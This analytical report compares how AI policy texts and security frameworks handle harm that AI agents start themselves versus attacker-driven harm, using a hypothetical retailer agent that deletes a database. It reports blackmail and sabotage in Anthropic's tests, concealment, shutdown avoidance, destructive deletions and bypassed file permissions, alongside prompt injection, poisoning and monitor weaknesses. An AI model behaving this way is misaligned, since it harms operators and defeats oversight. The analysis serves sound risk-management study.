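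### Government texts

President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples of the risk: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and allowing "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or concealment.

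The third example doesn't specify who evades control. It could cover a model that deceives its own operators or a criminal who uses a model to fool an inspector. The drafters probably had the deceptive model at least partly in mind, since the other two examples already cover the most obvious human abuses. If so, "dual-use" is an awkward name for the category. It suits a model that helps both defenders and attackers find software flaws, but when a model escapes its operator's control, nobody has put it to a second use.

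The definition also covers models that someone "could easily" modify to be dangerous. Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the Malicious Use report, explained why in the think tank CNAS's annotated copy of the order (2023). Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can often undo that training for a few hundred dollars.

The order required the Commerce Department to write guidelines for developers. One result was NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of a document known as AI 800-1. NIST quotes the whole definition in a footnote, including the clause on evading control, but limits the guidelines to the risk that people will deliberately misuse a model. In another footnote, it says they don't cover "risks from accidental AI harms to public safety". The document has appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse,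 the first two examples in the definition, but none on evading control, the third.

NIST referred developers to its more general AI guidance for other risks, so it wasn't telling them to ignore loss of control. But the drafters started from a definition that included loss of control and left it out of the guidelines. Among these documents, this is the clearest case of an official text that treats the model as a source of harm in its definition but not in its practical guidance. The guidelines were voluntary. NIST took comments on the second draft until March 15, 2025, and a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still called it a draft.

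By then the definition had lost its legal basis, because President Donald Trump had rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is in force and creates a new category, the "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify by assessing their cyber capabilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order has no clause on models evading human control, and its section on crime targets people who use AI to break into computers.

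The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security, citing the protection of AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks as an example. The shift isn't complete. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum requiring the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The government thus requires controllability in the AI it uses, but its test for covered frontier models measures only their cyber capabilities.

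The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead sets separate requirements for cybersecurity and robustness. Article 15 requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to be accurate, robust and secure. For cybersecurity, they must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, output or performance, including through data poisoning and adversarial examples. The robustness requirement, in the preceding paragraph of the article, is not limited to attacks. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise within the system, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans.

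A lawyer could argue that Article 15 covers an agent's harmful shortcut as an error within the system, even though the article's cybersecurity duty does not. But if a company gave the article to its security team, the team might implement only the cybersecurity duty. The retailer's maintenance agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway. The Act is in force, but companies don't yet have to comply with Article 15. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

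## Threat frameworks for AI agents, 2025 and 2026

OWASP wrote its first entry on excessive agency in 2023, when most people used language models only to produce text. As companies let models run code, send email and change databases, OWASP set up a separate group for agents, the Agentic Security Initiative, which published a list of threats in February 2025 and revised it that December. Microsoft, MITRE and Cisco also extended their frameworks to agents. All of them had to decide whether to treat an agent only as something attackers target and use, or also as a possible source of harm.

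### OWASP's 17 threats

The revised list, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), is for developers, architects and security staff. It describes threat modeling as analyzing a system "from an adversarial perspective", then quotes the four questions of the Threat Modeling Manifesto, none of which mentions an adversary.

Readers find the relevant threats by answering six questions about their agent. Does it decide its own steps, rely on stored memory, use tools, depend on authentication, need people to do its job, or work with other agents? These questions are about the system rather than an attacker, so they suit the retailer's maintenance agent well. Because that agent decides its own steps and uses tools, a reviewer would quickly reach the two groups of threats most relevant to the deleted database, but most of the descriptions there would be about attackers.

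This section sorts OWASP's threats by whether they need an attacker, based on the wording of each description in OWASP's detailed threat table. OWASP doesn't sort them this way.

| Attacker in the description | Threats | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Named ("attackers", "adversaries") | T2 tool misuse; T3 privilege compromise; T6 goal manipulation; T9 identity spoofing; T11 code attacks; T12 agent communication poisoning; T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems; T15 human manipulation; T17 supply chain compromise | 9 |
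| Implied ("attacks", "exploiting", "malicious") | T1 memory poisoning; T4 resource overload; T5 cascading hallucination attacks; T10 overwhelming the human in the loop; T13 rogue agents; T16 protocol abuse | 6 |
| Absent | T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviors; T8 repudiation and untraceability | 2 |

Some of these placements are debatable. OWASP writes that resource overload (T4) "targets" a system's computing power and memory, which suggests an attacker. But OWASP also notes that agents can start tasks and processes themselves, and an agent stuck in a loop could use up the same memory. If T4 moved to the last row, 14 of the 17 descriptions would still include an attacker.

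In T5, OWASP classifies an ordinary failure as an attack. The failure is hallucination, in which a model presents false information as true. In the example from OWASP's introduction, an agent mistakes a suspicious financial transaction for a legitimate one, and other agents accept the mistake and act on it. Nobody attacks anything in this example, but OWASP titled the entry "Cascading Hallucination Attacks", and in all four of its scenarios an attacker plants the false information.

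T8 is about poor logging, which makes harm hard to investigate but doesn't cause it. After the retailer's loss, good logs might show whether a hidden instruction or the agent's own reasoning led to the deletion. T7 is therefore the only one of the 17 threats whose description has the agent itself starting the harm.

### Misaligned and deceptive behaviors

T7 covers agents that take harmful or forbidden actions to reach their goals. According to the threat table, it arises when agents develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". OWASP distinguishes it from hallucination because the behavior comes from advanced reasoning and not just random error. The excessive agency entry had left out this cause. T7 fits the failure of the retailer's agent well, because the agent reasoned correctly that an empty database wouldn't clash with the update.

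A few pages later, OWASP describes the same threat differently. There it occurs "when attackers exploit prompt injection vulnerabilities" or an AI's tendency to get around constraints. Yet none of the five scenarios under that description has an attacker:

- A stock-trading agent makes unauthorized trades or orders restricted materials to meet a profit target.
- An agent manipulates its own availability targets to avoid being shut down.
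- An agent hires a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out, and falsely claims to have a vision impairment.
- A military drone treats its operator's order to abort as an obstacle to the mission.
- An agent trades shares on inside information about a merger.

These stories are poor evidence of how often agents do such things. The CAPTCHA story comes from a test of GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and the insider trading story closely resembles a simulation that researchers ran later that year. The US Air Force officer who told the drone story afterward said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment.

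OWASP also applies its threats to three imaginary systems. In the first, the example of T7 is an attacker who makes an office assistant steal data while it sends its user a normal-looking email summary. In the second, a home security system approves suspicious access requests because it puts convenience ahead of security. In the third, an agent that processes expense claims alters its own logic to reach a goal, but in the example under it, an attacker exploits the agent's speed targets to get fraudulent claims approved. Nearly 40 people contributed to the document, so the inconsistency may only mean that different people drafted different pages. Still, a developer who learned about T7 from these examples would probably take it for another kind of prompt injection.

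The recommended safeguards depend much less on there being an attacker. OWASP advises developers to run an agent's tools in a sandbox, isolated from production systems, and to grant access to a tool only while the agent needs it. It also advises them to require a user's approval for administrative actions and to monitor for unintended side effects. Sandboxing, temporary access or required approval could each have saved the retailer's orders.

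OWASP's advice on detection is narrower. It tells defenders to track how often an agent tries to change its goals, since repeated attempts "could indicate manipulation". An agent that nobody manipulated could also make such attempts because it found a shortcut.

### Rogue agents

OWASP defines the agents in T13, "Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems", as "malicious or compromised", which means that an adversary either introduced or corrupted them. Despite its name, the category therefore does not cover an agent that starts harm itself. In 2024, the security company Trend Micro had used "rogue" more broadly, dividing rogue AI into malicious, subverted and accidental kinds. The accidental kind results from human error or the technology's own limitations. Trend Micro also observed that accidental risks often come from a weakness that is neither an ATLAS technique nor an OWASP vulnerability.

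On December 9, 2025, OWASP (2025) published a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, for decision-makers as well as developers. Its last entry, ASI10, is also called "Rogue Agents", and OWASP's leaders have described it in different ways. In the slide presentation *Agentic Security*, the list's co-lead, Sotiropoulos (2026), calls rogue agents "compromised or malicious" on an overview slide marked "Release Candidate". On a later slide, he calls them "misaligned or compromised" and includes behavioral drift among the possible causes. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario describe the entry as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and don't mention compromise.

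Security companies that explain the list to customers disagree too. Snyk's online lesson *Rogue agents* defines rogue agents as malicious or compromised. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI10 Explained* calls the entry the standard's umbrella item for misalignment, including agents that exploit flaws in how their goals are specified. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* is between the two. It says an outside compromise can start an agent's drift, but the entry concerns how the agent behaves afterward. This reading allows for drift that starts some other way, and it seems the most sensible. Snyk agrees that the entry isn't about the initial intrusion, although its definition assumes there was one.

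OWASP's example for ASI10, the Replit agent that deleted a live database in July 2025, supports the broader reading. Neither Sotiropoulos's slides nor the launch post suggests that anyone had compromised that agent. An auditor who applied the words "malicious or compromised" strictly would have to reject the example.

OWASP released the update to the longer list on the same occasion, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the two documents as synchronized. The longer list files the Replit deletion under supply chain attacks, in which adversaries corrupt components that an agent depends on. It attributes the loss to poor separation between test and production environments, tools without a sandbox and "unvalidated prompt execution". These explain the loss well, but they don't include an adversary. A company that copied this classification into its own records would count the case as an attack.

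Only one of the ten summaries on Sotiropoulos's overview slide, the one for cascading failures (ASI08), clearly allows for a non-malicious cause. It describes "a single fault or malicious event" that spreads from agent to agent. In his example, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack, either because it hallucinated or because someone planted a false alert. In both cases, other agents respond by shutting down parts of the network.

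ASI10 fits the retailer's agent less well than its title suggests. Snyk explains that a rogue agent's actions can each look reasonable, and that the danger is a pattern that becomes harmful over time. Its main example is Indexer, a fictional agent that maintains a company's search index. Indexer reads a planted document that looks like an ordinary internal memo and recommends broader coverage and ranking by engagement. It treats the document as guidance on its job and starts following links outside its approved folders. Other agents come to rely on its index. Eventually it ranks security advisories so low that staff can't find them, although its permissions never changed. The retailer's agent, by contrast, did all its damage with one command, and may have behaved well for months before that.

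Indexer's trouble also starts with a hostile document, although Snyk wants readers to look past the intrusion. Snyk's real-world example involves no attacker. In 2012, a software deployment error at the trading firm Knight Capital left old code running on one server, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes through valid, authorized trades.

Snyk argues from these cases that, with agents, defenders must ask both who has authorization to do something and whether the agent is still what they authorized. The first question is the classical one in security, and practitioners also learned to ask it in the disputes over hacking tools. Snyk proposes a manifest, a file that declares which inputs, tools and outputs to expect from an agent. The software around the agent would reject anything else, even if the agent's permissions allowed it. The retailer's manifest might permit software updates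 but no deletion of customer records. This would be a cause-blind control. Snyk, which sells security software, concedes that such manifests are still an emerging practice.

### Microsoft's guidance

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. The taxonomy sorted them into security and safety failures, much as Microsoft's 2019 list separated attacks from unintended failures. In February 2026, Microsoft published more general guidance on threat modeling for AI.

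Under the guidance, teams first identify the assets they need to protect, then consider attacks. For an agent, these assets include the data it handles and the integrity of its actions and their effects. Teams should then ask what the system must never do. The retailer could have answered "delete the production database" without knowing why an agent might do it.

The guidance is narrower about causes. Microsoft writes that threat modeling has always focused on motivated adversaries and must now also cover "accidental misuse", which it defines as harmful failures without malicious intent. In the three common patterns it lists, users overestimate the system's intelligence, apply its output in situations it wasn't designed for, or accept wrong output because the errors are hard to spot. The user makes the mistake in all three, so they fit the looser version of the causal claim, in which harm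 begins with a user's intent or mistake. The engineer who asked the retailer's agent to install an update made none of these mistakes, unless trusting the agent at all counts as overestimating it.

Other parts of the guidance don't depend on who made a mistake. Microsoft recommends giving agents the least access they need and having a person approve irreversible actions, and says these controls "assume the model may misunderstand intent". It also treats some remaining risk as normal for systems whose behavior varies from run to run, so it aims to limit the spread of damage rather than make the model behave perfectly.

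Microsoft also proposes a different way to rank threats. Risk managers traditionally multiply a threat's impact by its likelihood, but Microsoft objects that a behavior that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global product. At 3 billion interactions a day, for example, it would occur about 3,000 times. Microsoft therefore wants teams to use impact to decide which threats get attention and likelihood to decide how to respond. People can review rare but severe failures, while frequent ones need automatic controls.

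This approach suits new agents because they have little history for estimating likelihoods. It is harder for a small company to follow, because the company cannot afford to prevent every disaster it can imagine. If several would be equally bad, it still needs some idea of which are more likely.

### MAESTRO, ATLAS and Cisco

The Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO, also from 2025, is a method for finding threats rather than a list of them. It divides a system of agents into seven layers, from the underlying model to the wider ecosystem in which agents interact, and analysts look for threats within and between layers. OWASP calls it a comprehensive extension of STRIDE and points practitioners to it. OWASP didn't organize its own list that way, partly because it worried that a full methodology would deter newcomers. Working through the layers should help an analyst notice parts of the system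 she would otherwise forget, but she could still miss the shortcut if she asked only how someone might attack each layer.

MITRE extended ATLAS to agents in October 2025 by adding 14 techniques and subtechniques with the security company Zenity. These include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration and stealing data through its tools. In all of them, an adversary acts on or through an agent, as ATLAS's design requires.

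Cisco, which makes networking equipment and security software, published a broader framework. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) set out to combine security and safety in one framework for "the full range of AI risks". They define AI safety as, among other things, helping AI systems behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values. By that definition, the retailer's agent is a safety problem.

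The framework has no natural place for the database deletion. Its safety half consists of 25 categories of harmful content, such as hate speech, scams and unauthorized medical advice. Chang and colleagues recognize that a model can produce such content without an attack, but a deleted database isn't content. The security half has 19 objectives, defined as "high-level attacker goals", along with 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. An assessor could file the deletion under a subtechnique for unsafe execution of files and system commands, but would have to invent an attacker. The framework even treats misalignment as something an attacker "coerces". NIST's earlier taxonomy of attacks narrowed the term "misalignment" in the same way.

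Chang and colleagues compare Cisco's framework, which they developed, with ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's lists and industry guidelines on seven dimensions, such as supply chain and multi-agent coverage. They give Cisco a "yes" on all seven, and no other column gets more than one. The comparison doesn't include whether a framework covers harmful actions that nobody requested. They planned to add a taxonomy for agents soon afterward, which could cover such actions. Until then, Cisco's framework was more likely than ATLAS to mislead a security team, because ATLAS's full name includes the word "adversarial", which indicates its limit.

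### Threat modeling and quality assurance

There is a good argument for leaving such failures out of a security framework, provided that someone else covers them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the AI auditing company Eticas, puts attacks under security and puts both misuse and unintentional failures under reliability. It separates them because "threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines".

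Throughout, the taxonomy combines two risks into one subcategory if auditors would always test them together, and splits a risk into two if it needs two different tests. An example in the paper, which uses published results from a public benchmark, shows why attacks need their own tests. Testers put an email address into a model's context and measured how often the model later revealed it. An early version of GPT-4 never did so when asked directly, so it would have passed an ordinary quality check. But after the testers showed it one example of a model disclosing such data, it revealed the address in 51 percent of trials, and after three examples, in 84 percent.

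Security testers have to look for the conditions under which a system fails worst, because attackers look for them too. To assess the risk of accidents, testers need to know how often the system fails in normal use. A system that does well on one kind of test may still do badly on the other. The retailer's agent might have resisted every hidden instruction a red team could devise and still deleted the database to install an update.

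Security teams and researchers have other reasons to keep the scope narrow. A team that defends against intruders needs to know who they are, what they want and what they have done recently, and none of that helps with an agent that has no hostile aim. Researchers who study one kind of attack have to say what their defense is supposed to stop, or nobody can tell whether it works. It is therefore not suspicious for a paper on prompt injection to leave out harmless requests that go wrong.

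Eticas also covers the other failures, with one category for reliability and another for agentic AI. The agentic AI category covers autonomous actions and their unintended consequences. Galdon Clavell and colleagues include the risk that an agent with deletion access "may over-interpret an instruction". This is the clearest treatment of the retailer's problem among these frameworks, and it comes from auditors whose work covers both security and reliability. A company that gives its security team only the attack category needs another team to handle the other categories.

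Existing rules would give many companies little help with that. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their categories with 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. They found close matches for security and misuse in 11, but for agentic AI in only five. The EU AI Act had only a weaker match for agentic AI. Eticas sells audits, so it benefits from showing that the rules leave gaps. But the dates support its explanation that legislators and standards bodies had finished most of these texts before companies started using agents widely.

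### The renamed institutes

The British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. In February, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the American institute, which is part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its priorities include cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons.

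Under their new priorities, both bodies continued to work on what models do unprompted, as well as on people who misuse or attack AI. In July 2025 the British institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. In January 2026 the American center asked the public for information on securing AI agents, and the risks it listed included models that pursue misaligned objectives without any hostile input. Both bodies therefore use "security" in a broader sense than Cisco's attacker goals or most of OWASP's 17 descriptions imply. NIST went further later in 2026, when it joined the NSA and CISA in defining control incidents, a category that excludes actions directed by an attacker.

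## Whether it matters that the model, not an attacker, caused the harm

When an agent deletes data, its operator can investigate whether anybody told it to, but that takes time and the data is gone either way. An operator whose safeguards worked equally well whether or not an attacker was involved might not bother to find out. Anthropic made the question of who caused the harm harder to avoid in June 2025, when it published a study that presented language models as possible insider threats, a kind of threat that security teams already plan for.

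### The blackmail tests

The study "Agentic Misalignment" followed up a test that Anthropic had described in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Researchers gave the model emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it with another AI system and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, although nobody had asked it to make threats. The programmer Simon Willison notes in a blog post, also titled *Agentic Misalignment*, that Anthropic tested 16 models and stressed that the problem wasn't limited to its own.

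Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Fortune called 79 percent the lowest rate, but VentureBeat gave a range of 65 to 96 percent for leading companies' models, so Fortune was probably comparing only the five it listed. In other scenarios models leaked defense blueprints, and in the most extreme one they could let an executive die by canceling an emergency alert. Benjamin Wright, a co-author of the study, told VentureBeat that agentic misalignment is when models "independently choose harmful actions to achieve their goals".

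These scenarios were contrived, and Anthropic called the one with the emergency alert "extremely contrived". The emails put a threat and a useful secret side by side, so the 96 percent rate is almost no guide to what an agent would do in an ordinary office. Later work gives this objection some support. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

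But one counterexample refutes the claim that harm *has to* begin with a user's intent. The researchers designed the scenario to tempt the model, but no user, operator or attacker in it wanted the blackmail. A similar case has since occurred outside the laboratory. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) treats this case as a warning sign.

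### Results from 2026 models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work by Kutasov and colleagues, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't rule out other misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero after training on similar scenarios, yet in unfamiliar situations the model misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Models may also recognize the test. Lynch and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognizing a test.

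Lynch and colleagues also searched for new failures in models from six developers. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorized change once. Ten other models never hid an unauthorized change in 200 runs, though all ten sometimes blocked or altered the experiment and told the team. In another simulation, models seldom sent confidential information to outsiders, and the model that did so most often did it in 3 of 20 runs.

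These numbers aren't a ranking of the models, because the researchers adjusted the scenarios until particular models failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. Even so, the results suggest that training had removed the blackmail without removing the wider tendency to override an operator.

### The model as an insider

The slogan "it depends who wields it" is hard to apply to the retailer's failing update if the model counts as the tool, because nobody wielded it to delete anything. If the model counts as an insider instead, the credentials and the delete command are the tools, and the model wields them. A practitioner can then keep the slogan and still list the model as a threat.

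The practitioner can also reuse existing methods. Companies limit the damage insiders can do by giving each person only the access the job needs, recording what people do with it and requiring a second person for dangerous steps. All of this carries over to agents, which work with legitimate credentials as employees do, as Schuett (2026) points out in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*. In *Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust*, Mannix (2026) wants risk managers in finance to take a more adversarial approach because the behavior of generative AI is so uncertain.

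This approach has fewer drawbacks with agents than with people. MITRE's *Our Approach* warns that labeling well-meaning employees as negligent implies blame and can increase the risk. An operator can cut an agent's permissions overnight without worrying about morale. Restricting an agent may still have drawbacks, though. In the simulation where Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the experiment, the project lead had first restricted its right to post.

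The main problem with the analogy is that it suggests human motives. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes intentional insiders as people who act for personal benefit or out of a grievance, such as a missed promotion. If Kutasov and colleagues are right about the dramatic story, a model that resorted to blackmail when it was about to be replaced was following a familiar plot and had no grievance, even though it looked just like such an insider. An investigator who looked for resentment in the case of the retailer's agent would find only that an update had failed to install.

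But insider threat has never required malice. CISA covers harm that insiders do "wittingly or unwittingly", and INSA, an association for the US intelligence community, has a category for people who cause harm "without malicious intent". CISA divides unintentional insiders into accidental ones, who make mistakes such as mistyping an email address, and negligent ones, who usually know the rules but ignore them. Negligence closely describes what the Replit agent did when it deleted a database during a code freeze, if Jason Lemkin's account is right. MITRE adds the "outsmarted" insider, a term that fits an agent that obeys a hidden instruction.

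These categories fit agents better than NIST's four threat sources do, except that CISA defines an insider as "any person" with authorized access. CISA could have widened the definition to include agents when it revised its guide to insider threats on September 9, 2026. But according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI covers only its use to deceive employees. Rex Booth, security chief at the software company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that he already counts "machine accounts or AI agents" as insiders.

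SANS, a security training organization, recommends that companies hunt for malicious insiders and help well-meaning ones by making security simple. An agent needs both approaches, because its operator can't tell in advance which kind of insider it will resemble. The retailer could try to provoke its agent into taking harmful shortcuts on a test system, and also write clearer instructions.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reserves the term "agentic insider threat" for failures that come from training, with no outside adversary. It compares such an agent to a loyal employee who has absorbed a slightly wrong version of the company's goals. This comparison fits the retailer's agent much better than the one to a disgruntled employee. The survey also concludes that no test before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat, but only because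 it defines the term as an agent that behaves correctly in tests. Anthropic's tests caught models misbehaving, so companies can find some of these agents in time.

### The case that the cause is secondary

Removing the agent's permission to delete the production database would prevent the damage in all four versions of the retailer's story. The retailer would also not have to argue about whether a vague instruction authorized the damage.

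On this view, security teams should worry about what an agent can access. *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access people give them. *The model may not be your biggest risk* (Lorica, 2026) argues that a mediocre model that can change a lot of data may be more dangerous than a stronger one that is tightly sandboxed. Lorica applies this even to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, since people had switched off the safety filters and overestimated the network isolation. NSA guidance on agents also treats AI security as part of established cybersecurity.

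In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that whether a model is safe depends largely on where and how people deploy it. They give the example of a phishing email, where the malicious part is the page or attachment the email leads to. The model writing the email doesn't have access to that part, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that email scanners and lists of blocked addresses are better defenses.

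The same reasoning applies to deletion. Wiping a database is routine on a test system but disastrous on a live one, and an agent with the wrong address may be unable to tell which it has reached. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" recommends controlling AI with familiar engineering methods, including least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its job requires.

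Their 2024 essay is mainly about misuse, and they say its argument applies less strongly to accidents. A reply to it, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, recommends deciding case by case whether to change the model or its surroundings. Anthropic's blackmail results support the reply. In the same scenario, the blackmail rate fell from as much as 96 percent for Opus 4 to zero for later models. Some of the later models may have recognized the test, but a difference that large must come partly from the models.

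The blackmail test also shows a limit of controls that ignore whether the model or an attacker caused the harm. An agent that handles email has to be able to read and send messages, and those permissions are enough to blackmail someone. An operator could have a person approve every message, but then the agent would save much less work.

Capable agents also get around some controls. For example, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview got around its file permissions. The operator therefore needs to know whether a control has to stop a careless program or one that will search for a way past it.

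### The case that the cause matters

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, want risk managers to plan for both accidents and attacks because the two follow different patterns. A failure that happens by accident once in a million uses will probably keep happening at about that rate, but an attacker who learns what triggers it can cause it every time.

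Engineers therefore measure success differently for accidents and attacks. To reduce accidents, they try to minimize a system's average loss over the inputs they expect, while to defend against attacks, they try to minimize the largest loss an opponent could cause through its inputs.

Improving one measure can worsen the other. Qi and colleagues note that training a model to resist doctored inputs can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. A defense that determined attackers have learned to bypass may still prevent many accidents, so a security team that judged it only by its performance against attacks could discard a useful defense.

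Agents complicate this division. Qi and colleagues treat accident rates as fairly stable once measured, but the blackmail rate changed greatly from one Claude model to the next. A retailer would have to measure its agent's error rate again whenever the vendor replaced the model, which it wouldn't have to do for flood risk.

The cause also affects how the harm can be detected. A login from an unfamiliar country may reveal a stolen password, but the retailer's agent would have used its normal account from its normal machine. Booth told SecureWorld that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account. To catch the shortcut, a monitor would have to compare each command with the task and flag that deleting the orders shouldn't be part of installing an update.

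Knowing the cause helps most with the repair. If an outsider hid an instruction in a support ticket, the retailer should find the ticket, block the sender and look for similar tickets. None of that helps if the agent found the shortcut itself, because the agent may delete the next database that clashes with an update. The retailer then has to restrict or replace the agent and warn the vendor, whose other customers may run the same model.

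The model's developer also needs to know why the model caused the harm, because the fix may be to change its training, which isn't an option with a human attacker. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded behavior like the blackmail. They concluded instead that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, so it hadn't taught the model how to behave when it had tools. In one experiment, they cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent by training a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about AIs that behave well.

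Legal responsibility may also depend on the cause. According to Qi and colleagues, a company in the United States that installed no guardrails could be liable when its model fails and causes harm. A company that followed best practice might escape liability if users bypassed the guardrails, because their actions could break the causal link between the company and the harm. When the failure originates in the model, there are no such users to blame. The law is unsettled, but if this is right, companies have a reason to prefer attributing the harm to an attack.

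Organizations can also neglect whichever cause of harm their vocabulary leaves out. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 report on one of Meta's language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. In 2014 US regulators had to issue separate guidance to make medical device manufacturers consider cybersecurity, although safety rules already existed. In both examples the neglected cause was attacks, the opposite of what AI threat models are accused of neglecting. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) recommends much the same remedy as Qi and colleagues, including tests for both accidental failures and weaknesses that attackers could exploit.

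### Counting both kinds of harm

Some invented numbers make the two cases easier to compare. Suppose that a company's agents face 40 attacks a month, of which 1 percent succeed. They also carry out 100,000 tasks a month, and 1 in 50,000 ends in harm that nobody asked for. Then:

Harmful events per month = attacks × success rate + tasks × rate of uninstructed harm

= 40 × 0.01 + 100,000 × 1/50,000

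= 0.4 + 2 = 2.4

The company could try to improve this in several ways. The last row of the table applies if the company can remove the dangerous permission from agents that face 90 percent of the attacks and do 90 percent of the tasks, and if every harmful event requires that permission.

| Change | Events from attacks | Events from uninstructed harm | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 2 | 2.4 |
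| Halve the attacks' success rate | 0.2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Halve the rate of uninstructed harm | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Remove the permission from 90 percent of both | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

The table supports the cause-blind argument. Removing the permission cuts the total by 90 percent and would do so even if the split between attacks and uninstructed harm were reversed, so the company doesn't have to settle any hard cases first.

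But the company still has to decide whether removing the permission is worth the trouble. If its threat model included only attackers, it would expect 0.4 harmful events a month, one sixth of the true number, and might reasonably leave the agents' permissions alone. If it instead spent the money on halving the attacks' success rate, it would expect to halve the harm but would reduce it by only about 8 percent. So even if a company relies on controls that work regardless of the cause, it has to count harm from both causes to decide how much to spend on them.

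Small changes to the invented numbers can make attackers the bigger problem. If someone finds a hidden instruction that works every time, each of the 40 attacks causes a harmful event. Attackers may also choose more valuable targets. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an accident, attacks account for two thirds of the expected loss, although they cause only one sixth of the events.

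A defense can also increase the total. Suppose that training the model to resist attacks halves their success rate but makes the model slightly less reliable, so that uninstructed harm rises from 1 task in 50,000 to 1 in 40,000. The total then rises from 2.4 events a month to 0.2 + 2.5 = 2.7, but a company that tracked only attacks would record this as a success.

### Copies of one model

The formula gives an average, and very different patterns can have the same average. If the two uninstructed events a month happen independently, the company will see none in about 14 percent of months and more than five in fewer than 2 percent. But copies of one model can make the same bad choice in the same situation. The average would also be two if nothing went wrong in 99 months out of 100 and, in the other month, a faulty update led 200 agents to delete their databases. A team that could restore two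 databases in a month might not manage 200 in a day.

Human employees share some habits, but copies of one model are identical, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes. Successful attacks on them are correlated too, since a hidden instruction that fools one copy will probably fool many of the others.

Shared failures also weaken the common safeguard of having a second model check the first. Suppose the company's reviewer model must approve every command and independently misses 1 in 100 harmful ones. Uninstructed harm then falls from 2 events a month to 0.02. If the reviewer is a copy of the first model and accepts the same reasoning every time, the rate stays at 2 events a month.

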